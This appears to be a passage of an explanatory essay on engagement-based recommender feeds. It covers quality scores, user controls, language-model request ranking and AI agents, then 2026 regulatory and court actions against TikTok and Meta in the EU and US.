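The evidence that the model works is also limited. The researchers check whether its inferences are plausible, such as whether a retweet implies more value than a click, and deliberately don't judge it by engagement. They rejected two earlier versions because the inferences weren't plausible, so the final inferences partly reflect what they expected to find. They suggest comparing the model's estimates with survey answers, but don't do so in the paper.

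### Who decides what counts as quality?

Unlike surveys and anchors, which estimate what one person thinks of an item, a quality score is the same for every viewer. Companies produce these scores in several ways. Google pays people to rate search results using about 200 pages of published guidelines. YouTube uses classifiers, models trained to sort items into categories, to predict whether a video is "sensationalistic tabloid content" or "authoritative". LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice". Facebook has used a website's position in the web's network of links.

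A company can also turn ordinary users' answers into a quality score by combining them for each item. Pinterest had users rate the visual quality of 5,000 Pins, the images people save on the service, with several ratings per image to reduce noise. According to a summary on thenote.app, it then trained a model to predict which of two images people would rate higher. The model works from the images, so it can score ones nobody has rated. Pinterest uses it in its home feed, related Pins and search to avoid rewarding clickbait. An attractive picture can still be misleading, so a score for visual quality removes only some kinds of clickbait.

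Another method favors posts liked by people who usually disagree with each other. Suppose 1,000 left-leaning and 1,000 right-leaning users see two posts. The first gets 300 likes from the left and 10 from the right, and the second gets 100 from each. The first has more total likes, 310 to 200. But if a service scores each post by its like rate in the group that liked it less, the second wins, 10% to 1%. Researchers call this "bridging-based" ranking.

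A 2020 Facebook study found that comments with engagement from a politically diverse audience tended to be much higher quality than those popular with only one side. Twitter used a similar idea for Birdwatch, now Community Notes, in which users write corrections to tweets. Twitter's researchers found that people rated the notes Birdwatch selected as more helpful, and that these notes were better at correcting false information.

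Faking diverse approval is harder than buying likes, because the fake accounts need histories that place them on different sides. But the method doesn't suit content meant for a small group. A post that is very useful to people with a rare disease, or a joke that only chess players understand, may get no approval from anyone else. Both sides can also share a mistaken belief, so their agreement doesn't prove that a post is true.

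Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) argue in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that nobody can avoid deciding what quality is, although the need to decide is the usual objection to quality scores. A rule against false news doesn't determine which true news a recommender should select, and a company that stops optimising for engagement has to optimise for something else. Ravi Iyer, a former Meta researcher, made the same point about the default when he told Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that "not making a choice is still a choice."

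That is a good reply to anyone who thinks engagement is neutral, but it doesn't show that a company's standard of quality is legitimate. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the survey question "Is this kind of post good for the world?" because the answers correlated with existing measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can try different wordings until it finds "an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention". The survey then appears to let users set a standard that the company has already chosen.

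Publishing the standard, as Google does for search, at least lets outsiders criticise it, but it also shows publishers what to imitate. Imitation is harmless when the criterion is hard to meet without doing good work, but a problem when the criterion is superficial, such as a sober headline. Quality scores can also reduce engagement at first, even where they later improve retention.

### Controls that few people use

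Letting users decide would avoid much of this argument, but most platforms at the workshop said that, apart from following accounts, at most a few percent of their users use the available controls. Defaults therefore matter far more than settings. When Instagram let people choose to hide like counts, 0.72% did, whereas 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

People use controls more when doing so takes less effort, and one platform raised participation as much as tenfold by prompting users or making controls easier to find. Facebook and Instagram put a small X on each post that users can click to remove it from their feed. In 2022 Facebook trained a model to predict this kind of light negative feedback and used it in ranking. Compared with a control group, survey ratings of posts as "worth your time" rose by 3.3%, ratings of posts as helpful for understanding political issues rose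 by 3.9%, and the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8% to 10%. Facebook found that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones, so even a rare signal can be useful when a model predicts it for all users.

But the people who use controls are unrepresentative, and some use them tactically. A 2019 study of Twitter found people reporting or dismissing tweets to help their own accounts or causes. Some platforms respond by limiting how much any one person's signals count, or by giving more weight to people whose past reports were reliable.

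Controls can also make users happier without giving them what they asked for. Stray, Halevy and colleagues cite one study in which placebo controls, which do nothing, may have increased satisfaction, and another in which users did not notice the large effects of working controls. User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a control works. People may also ask for things that harm them. If a service can tell that someone has an eating disorder, and they ask for dieting videos, following the instruction may be worse for them than ignoring it.

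### Asking the feed for something in words

Most controls offer a fixed list of choices, such as fewer posts by one account. Language models make it possible to accept requests such as "respectful posts from people I disagree with". Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, propose a way of adding such a request to an ordinary ranking score:

new score = existing score + *w* × predicted fit between the item and the request,

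where *w* determines how much the request counts. A language model could judge the fit directly, but it would have to read every item again for each request, and a large service may have billions of items. The researchers instead do most of the work in advance:

1. One language model writes requests of the kind users might make.
2. Another rates how well various items fit each request, which produced 220,000 examples for their film recommender.
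3. Two smaller models learn to turn requests and items into lists of numbers whose dot product approximates those ratings.
4. The service computes the numbers for every item in advance, so a new request needs only one calculation of its own, followed by quick multiplications.

X's feed finds posts from unfamiliar accounts in much the same way. The speed lets a request affect which items the service retrieves, instead of only reordering a short list that may contain nothing suitable. For "Movies with inclement weather", the film system's results included *The Day After Tomorrow* and *The Perfect Storm*. For "Movies with a green ogre", it began with two *Shrek* films and then, having few real matches, continued with *Kung Fu Panda* and *Jumanji*.

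The researchers tested the system with 19 users of the film-rating site Letterboxd. Each spent eight minutes looking for films using only genre and decade filters, and eight minutes using the same filters plus a box for requests. The order varied between participants.

| Measure | Filters only | Filters and requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of expressing preferences (1–7) | 3.2 | **6.2** |
| Control over recommendations (1–7) | 4.4 | **5.4** |
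| Satisfaction with recommendations (1–7) | 4.9 | **5.7** |
| Effort (1–7) | 3.4 | 3.6 (not significant) |
| Recommended films already watched | 15% | **5%** |
| Recommended films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% (not significant) |

People clearly found it easier to say what they wanted, but the evidence that they got it is weaker. They judged the recommendations during the session, before watching any new film, so their satisfaction, like a click, reflects expectations. They also knew when they had the request box, and the study had no placebo version. The drop in recommendations of films they had already seen is harder to explain as a placebo effect, but it shows that the recommendations were more novel, not that they were better.

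The study also didn't test how to balance requests against engagement. The researchers combined two rankings, one by engagement and one by fit with the request, and gave the fit ranking a weight of 0.995. A film therefore had to be about 200 places higher in the engagement ranking to make up for being one place lower in the fit ranking. That weight is reasonable for someone searching for a film, but in an everyday feed, where people describe only a small part of what they like, it would discard most of the information the service has about them.

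Carroll and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a language model played a user trying to make one person's recommendations resemble another's. Its requests closed roughly 30% to 45% of the gap that remained after the best choice of filters. But the simulated user could see the target list and try several times, whereas real people often don't know what they want until they see it. One participant in the Letterboxd study kept her request vague because she didn't want "to just be given exactly what I want".

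Instagram has since released a simpler control, "Your Algorithm", to a very large audience. It shows users an AI-generated summary of their interests and lets them type topics they want to see more or less of, according to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025). It began with Reels in the United States in December 2025, reached the Explore page in April 2026 and covered all of Instagram, in English, by June. Some recommended posts now carry a label naming the interest behind them, so users can see that the control has an effect.

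The company still decides what users can ask for. Users can't request fewer ads, as Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* pointed out. Choosing topics also doesn't cover much of what people object to. Someone may want political news without the insults, or cooking videos that don't withhold the result until the end. According to EMARKETER's *Instagram’s Your Algorithm gives users more feed control, raising stakes for advertisers*, Adam Mosseri has said users will be able to ask for "moods, vibes, or content types", which would help with some of these cases.

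Instagram's announcements give no figures for how many people use the feature or whether it makes them more satisfied. Social Media Today's *Instagram rolls out algorithm control option to all English speaking users* predicted that few people would bother to use it, which would match the low use of other controls. Typing a sentence takes more effort than pressing a button, although one sentence can replace hundreds of presses.

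Typed requests are difficult for outsiders to game because each affects only one person's feed. Creators can still try to game the model that matches items to requests, for example by describing an angry video as "respectful debate". Feeds for people who never type a request still depend on the company's default.

### Agents that choose for the user

A more radical option is software that works for the user instead of the service. A personal AI agent could read a feed, remove what the user doesn't want and reorder the rest. The browser extension in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did something similar, but it worked only on desktop computers, a serious limit because so many people use these services through phone apps.

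Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, expect platforms to resist such agents, which they compare to ad blockers. Early ad blockers could inspect and cancel a browser's requests as they happened. In 2019 Google announced a redesign of Chrome extensions that makes them submit a limited number of rules in advance. Google cited security and performance, but it is also the largest seller of the ads being blocked. The change made ad blockers less capable without banning any. Firefox kept the older system, so users who wanted full blocking could switch browsers.

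Email spam filters improved greatly as large providers took them over, but senders lost the open forums where they could once challenge a filtering decision. Gamba and colleagues see a similar risk in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI agents to other software. Platform providers sit on the governing board of the foundation that controls it, and users' organisations have no formal standing there. Four historical cases can't predict what will happen to feeds, and an agent could reorder a web page without using this protocol. But the ad-blocker case shows that a company doesn't have to forbid software that acts for users in order to restrict it.

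An agent also needs a target. If it learns from what its owner watches, it will have the same difficulty as the feed in distinguishing enjoyment from an inability to stop. If it follows written instructions, it depends on people knowing what they want and taking the trouble to say so. Its advantage over the service's own ranking is that its developer doesn't necessarily earn more when the owner stays longer, but it would lose this advantage if it were funded by advertising.

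## What have courts and regulators decided about feeds built on engagement?

Until recently, companies decided for themselves how much weight to give surveys, quality scores and users' instructions. In 2026 courts and regulators began to intervene. Their measures concern what a ranking aims for, the personal data it uses, features such as autoplay, or how old users must be. By early December, the European Commission had told TikTok that it wanted the app's ranking to aim for something different, but had not ordered the change. American laws mostly restrict personalised feeds for minors, and the judge who ordered Meta to pay $567 million did not require changes to its algorithms.

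### The Commission's case against TikTok

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's main law on online platforms. Article 28 requires platforms open to minors to protect minors' privacy, safety and security, and Articles 34 and 35 require the largest services to assess and reduce the systemic risks they create (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). These duties don't prescribe how platforms rank content, so the Commission has to show that TikTok's ranking creates a risk the company failed to deal with.

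The European Commission opened a case against TikTok in 2024 and published preliminary findings on the app's "addictive design" on 6 February 2026, according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026). The findings covered infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the recommender system. The Commission considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss and said its parental controls required too much time and skill from parents. It wanted TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system.

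In a statement quoted by The Journal, TikTok called this a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and promised to challenge it. The company also points to its existing safeguards. RTÉ reports that accounts of 13- to 17-year-olds have a default limit of 60 minutes a day, and that a guided meditation interrupts their feed after 10pm.

The findings of 6 November go further because they concern the ranking itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which interacting with one type of video brings more of the same. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. It objects that the system treats repeated watching and liking as "positive signs of interest", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's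 *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026).

According to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026), EU officials told journalists that they want TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want instead of on signals such as viewing time. The officials said they knew of no regulator that had taken such action against a large platform's engagement-based ranking before. They obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They concluded that TikTok's attempts to vary the feed don't work, that refreshing it helps only briefly, and that pressing "not interested" stops working after a while.

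Outsiders can't check these conclusions, because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret to prevent platforms from gaming them. The finding about the "not interested" button seems to conflict with the audit by Kaplan and colleagues, in which the button worked well over the next 200 videos. Both results could be right if the button works at first and later viewing gradually outweighs its effect.

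The findings are preliminary, and TikTok can examine the evidence and reply. A final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover. TikTok did not immediately respond to Martin's request for comment, but Bot Mutiny says the company disputes the findings. Another set of preliminary findings, from July, concerns protections on minors' accounts.

Martin also recounts TikTok's use of a holdout group to test safety features. According to an internal review reported by Bloomberg, about 10% of TikTok's users did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One of them was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Nobody can know whether the changes would have protected him. A company needs a comparison group to learn whether a safeguard works, but it can use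 a smaller group or a shorter test when it already suspects serious harm.

### A proposed European rule on ranking

Commission officials say the TikTok investigation directly inspired part of the KIDS Act, a proposal that the Commission adopted on 17 September 2026. Article 10 covers recommender systems for people under 18. According to Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, it would require services to:

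- give "primary weight" to preferences that users state explicitly;
- switch off, by default, recommendations driven by implicit signals from a minor's behaviour, such as viewing time;
- stop using personal data collected outside the service;
- avoid suggesting content that puts minors at risk, including through repetition;
- evaluate the system with measures of quality, safety and mental health.

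Article 9, on design, would ban features likely to encourage compulsive use by minors, such as endless feeds without meaningful breaks. Other articles would stop children under 15 from opening their own accounts and let parents set up limited accounts for 13- and 14-year-olds, with at most an hour of use a day.

The European Parliament and member states must agree before any of this becomes law (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). The Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines on Article 28 already separate implicit engagement signals from explicit input, which the Knight-Georgetown Institute describes as a first for any regulatory framework. The Commission has since also proposed a Digital Fairness Act. According to Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, these two proposals are the first EU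 legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

### State laws on feeds for minors

California passed its Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) in 2024. The law defines an "addictive feed" as, roughly, one that a service personalises from a user's past behaviour. Rijo (2026), in *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss*, describes the three provisions that TikTok is challenging. A service may not give such a feed to anyone under 18 without a parent's verified consent, must limit minors to one hour of the feed a day unless the parent changes the setting, and must let the parent make a non-personalised feed the default. From January 2027, services will have to check whether their Californian users are adults.

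Earlier litigation by NetChoice, a technology trade group, blocked other parts of the law that would have restricted notifications at certain hours, hidden like counts by default and made companies publish how many minors use their services.

In September 2026 California adopted a stricter law for under-16s. It bans personalised recommendation feeds and autoplay (Stanciuc, 2026, *California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s*). Rijo (2026), in *California fines platforms up to $50,000 per child served addictive feeds*, reports that only the state can enforce the penalties. At the maximum of $50,000 per child, a service that broke the law for 10,000 children could owe $500 million. TikTok has challenged this law in court too.

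New York's SAFE for Kids Act resembles SB 976. The state finished writing the detailed rules in July 2026, and they take effect on 25 January 2027. *New York's SAFE for Kids rules will restrict addictive algorithmic feeds* (Kalau, 2026) reports that services will need a parent's consent to give under-18s algorithmic feeds or send them notifications overnight. MediaPost's *NY Social Media Restrictions Take Effect In January* (2026) adds that services must confirm users' ages and may not base recommendations to minors on their personal data.

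### Is a ranking speech?

TikTok, Meta and Google sued over SB 976 on the same day in November 2025. They argue that the First Amendment protects choosing videos for a user as editorial expression, like a newspaper's choice of stories. They rely on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court treated a platform's moderation choices as protected expression.

On 5 August 2026, the federal judge Edward Davila refused to block the law while the cases continue, because he thought the companies were unlikely to win. According to *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026), he reasoned that moderation can be speech because banning videos about self-harm, for example, expresses a moral judgement. A service that recommends cat videos has only predicted that this user will watch them, without expressing the view that cats are good. On this reasoning,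 a personalised feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

The comparison fits the predictions in a ranking score better than the weights, because the predictions come from data, while people at the company choose the weights. Ordinary feeds also include quality scores, which look much more like the moral judgements that Davila considers expressive. A court that followed his reasoning closely might have to treat different terms of the same ranking score differently.

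But a choice made by people doesn't necessarily convey a message. If a company picks whichever weights bring the most people back, it is pursuing a business aim, not telling users anything about the videos. TikTok's own figures also support the state's case. According to TikTok's complaint, people in the United States uploaded more than 7 billion videos in 2025, or about 19 million a day. TikTok cites this to show that users need personalisation, and it is good evidence of that, but it also means that no editor can have looked at most of what the feed recommends.

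The companies have appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In its brief to that court, filed on 6 October, California argues that personalised feeds are "habit-forming, addictive, and cause an array of harms to children", according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026). The provisions apply during the appeal. Davila has only predicted who will win, and the appeals court may take a different view of ranking.

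If courts uphold his distinction, it will protect some laws more than others. A law against using a child's viewing history restricts an input without favouring any point of view. A law that required feeds to promote "good" posts would make the government a judge of speech, which is much harder to defend under the First Amendment.

### New Mexico's case against Meta

New Mexico sued Meta in 2023, after investigators set up a profile of a fictional 13-year-old girl. Its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, said that sexualised content and solicitations from predators soon flooded the account.

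In March 2026 a jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties on Meta under New Mexico's consumer protection law. *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars* (rawveg, 2026), a blog post that quotes the later court order, explains the sum as the legal maximum of $5,000 for each of about 75,000 violations. According to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*, the jury found that Meta had hidden the full extent of the harm its apps do to mental health. The verdict therefore punished Meta for misleading the public and did not require it to change how it ranked posts.

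Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the rest of the case without a jury. On 6 August he ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treating young people. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reports that he concluded Meta had contributed to the state's youth mental health crisis. Meta disagrees and says it will appeal.

Meta had invoked Section 230, a federal law that generally shields online services from liability for what their users post. According to the order as quoted by rawveg, Biedscheid rejected this defense because the state's claim targeted "various platform designs and features, rather than third-party content". Torrez had asked for changes to the recommendation systems, but Biedscheid granted "no abatement relief relative to the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms". The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with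 $567M child safety fund* (2026) reports that he declined because ordering such changes could conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment.

These two positions conflict less than they seem to. A court can award money for past harm after deciding only that a design contributed to it. A court that orders a new ranking has to say what the ranking should favour, and then supervise the company's choices about other people's posts. The result is still odd, because the company must pay for harm its platforms contributed to but may keep the ranking as it is.

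*New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the order requires safety measures over five years. Meta must improve its tools for estimating users' ages, try within two years to build a model that better identifies children under 13, and make underage accounts easier to report. Raw Story's *Meta branded 'public nuisance' and bludgeoned with 'historic' $567 million judgment* (2026) reports that Torrez called the judgment historic but complained that decades-old laws still limit the state's power to protect children.

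Biedscheid declined to order changes to Meta's algorithms one day after Davila found that personalised ranking probably isn't protected speech. The judges faced different questions, since Davila was reviewing a law the legislature had already written. Settlements offer a third route, because a company can accept terms that a legislature might not be allowed to impose. Meta agreed to child-safety rules in a court-enforced settlement in late August. Stonelake (2026), a former Meta director who has sued the company, argues in *Meta’s Agreed Child Safety Rules and How Congress Makes Them Law* that the agreement shows such rules are feasible, but that a law imposing them broadly wouldn't survive constitutional review.

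### Does the harm come from content or from design?

Companies can object that the danger comes from particular videos and messages and has little to do with design. The New Mexico investigation gives this some support, since solicitations from strangers are a problem under any ranking. A statement quoted in RTÉ's account of TikTok's safeguards, that more screen time is only weakly associated with exposure to harmful content and abusive experiences, also gives it some support.

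The Commission anticipated the objection, and its investigators deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. Officials say these can look harmless on their own but do damage when a vulnerable person sees hundreds of them. A moderator judging one video at a time would have no reason to remove any of them, so only a change to the feed could help.

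This is a good answer, but the argument still depends on content. A feed that showed someone hundreds of cooking videos would work the same way, and the Commission probably wouldn't have brought a case about it. The alleged harm comes from repeating certain subjects, so TikTok might address much of the complaint by limiting those subjects and still ranking everything else by watch time.

Regulators also have a legal reason to emphasise design. Dreyer explains in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that EU member states have traditionally judged content for young people because such judgements depend on national culture. Rules about notifications and recommender systems can instead rest on the EU's power to regulate its internal market. In the United States, framing a claim around design helps it get past Section 230. The emphasis on design in these cases is therefore not by itself evidence that design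 causes most of the harm.

### What would replace the personalised feed?

Chronological feeds also have faults. In the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram, they showed people more content from untrustworthy sources. A 14-year-old who follows few accounts may also find little of interest in one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Personalization and Youth Online* (2026) concludes that no single measure addresses all the risks of personalisation and that each has drawbacks.

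But a ban on using a minor's behaviour doesn't have to produce a purely chronological feed. A service could apparently still filter out spam and clickbait using quality scores, which don't depend on the viewer. The KIDS Act would also keep personalised feeds but change what they are based on. The 2020 experiments measured political and news content seen mostly by adults during an election year, so they don't show whether a teenager would be better off with a chronological feed.

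### The privacy cost of age checks

To treat minors differently, a service has to know which users are minors, which means checking adults' ages too. The KIDS Act would give services six months to establish whether existing account holders are under 15, and would require them to disable accounts whose holders' ages they couldn't establish. TikTok has about 170 million users in the EU. If it failed to establish the age of 1% of them, it would have to disable about 1.7 million accounts, many belonging to adults.

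The proposal reduces this drawback in two ways. Services would generally use an EU age verification system instead of each building its own. Dreyer adds that they could skip the check when they are already highly confident of a user's age, for example because the account is old enough or has a credit card attached. Anonymous use would still become harder, and someone could lose years of contacts and posts because of a mistake.

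Some rules need fewer age checks than others. The KIDS Act's design rules would apply to every user unless the service has established that they are an adult, so a company could comply with them without checking ages by giving everyone the safer feed. The November findings against TikTok don't depend on age, because the alleged harm extends to vulnerable adults. A rule about the ranking itself can protect people without identifying them, which is a strong argument for it.

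### Which rules would change the target?

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| DSA findings on TikTok, February | Preliminary | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and, in general terms, the recommender |
| DSA findings on TikTok, November | Preliminary | **Target of the ranking** |
| KIDS Act | Proposal | **Target of the ranking** for under-18s, outside data, design features, minimum age |
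| SB 976 | Main feed provisions apply during the appeal | Behavioural data, daily time and parental consent for under-18s |
| California's September law | Adopted, TikTok has sued | Personalised feeds and autoplay for under-16s |
| New York's SAFE for Kids Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Personal data, overnight notifications and parental consent for under-18s |
| New Mexico order | Meta says it will appeal | Payment and age detection, but not the ranking |

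Time limits and parental consent only restrict exposure, so the service can rank exactly as before during the permitted hour or once a parent agrees. Restricting exposure can still help, since voluntary limits reduced use in the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues. But TikTok already gives teenagers a default limit of 60 minutes, so the one-hour rule may matter for its users mainly because a parent rather than the teenager controls the setting.

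Banning the use of personal data changes a ranking's inputs but not necessarily its target. Suppose a service showed every 15-year-old the same videos, ordered by the share of all viewers who reach the end. The service would probably comply with a ban on personalised feeds, because the ranking would use nothing about the person watching. But it would still be maximising completion rate, and creators would still gain by withholding the ending.

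Article 10 of the KIDS Act and the change the Commission wants from TikTok would affect the target directly, but they would be hard to enforce, partly because "primary weight" has no obvious meaning in a ranking score. Suppose a service gives a weight of 10 to how well a video fits a user's stated wishes, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a weight of 1 to each predicted second of viewing. A video that fits perfectly and has 20 predicted seconds scores 30. A video that doesn't fit at all but has 45 predicted seconds scores 45 and ranks higher, despite the larger weight on stated wishes. A regulator would therefore need to test how often those wishes change what people see.

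Regulators would also have to decide whether predicted survey answers count as explicit input. The survey itself does, but Meta's model for Facebook Reels predicts the answers partly from the same behavioural predictions that the feed already uses. Viewing behaviour will therefore keep much of its influence if the rules allow predicted answers. If they don't, a service will know very little about the many people who never answer a survey or use a control, and will have to choose their videos by popularity, quality or the accounts they follow.
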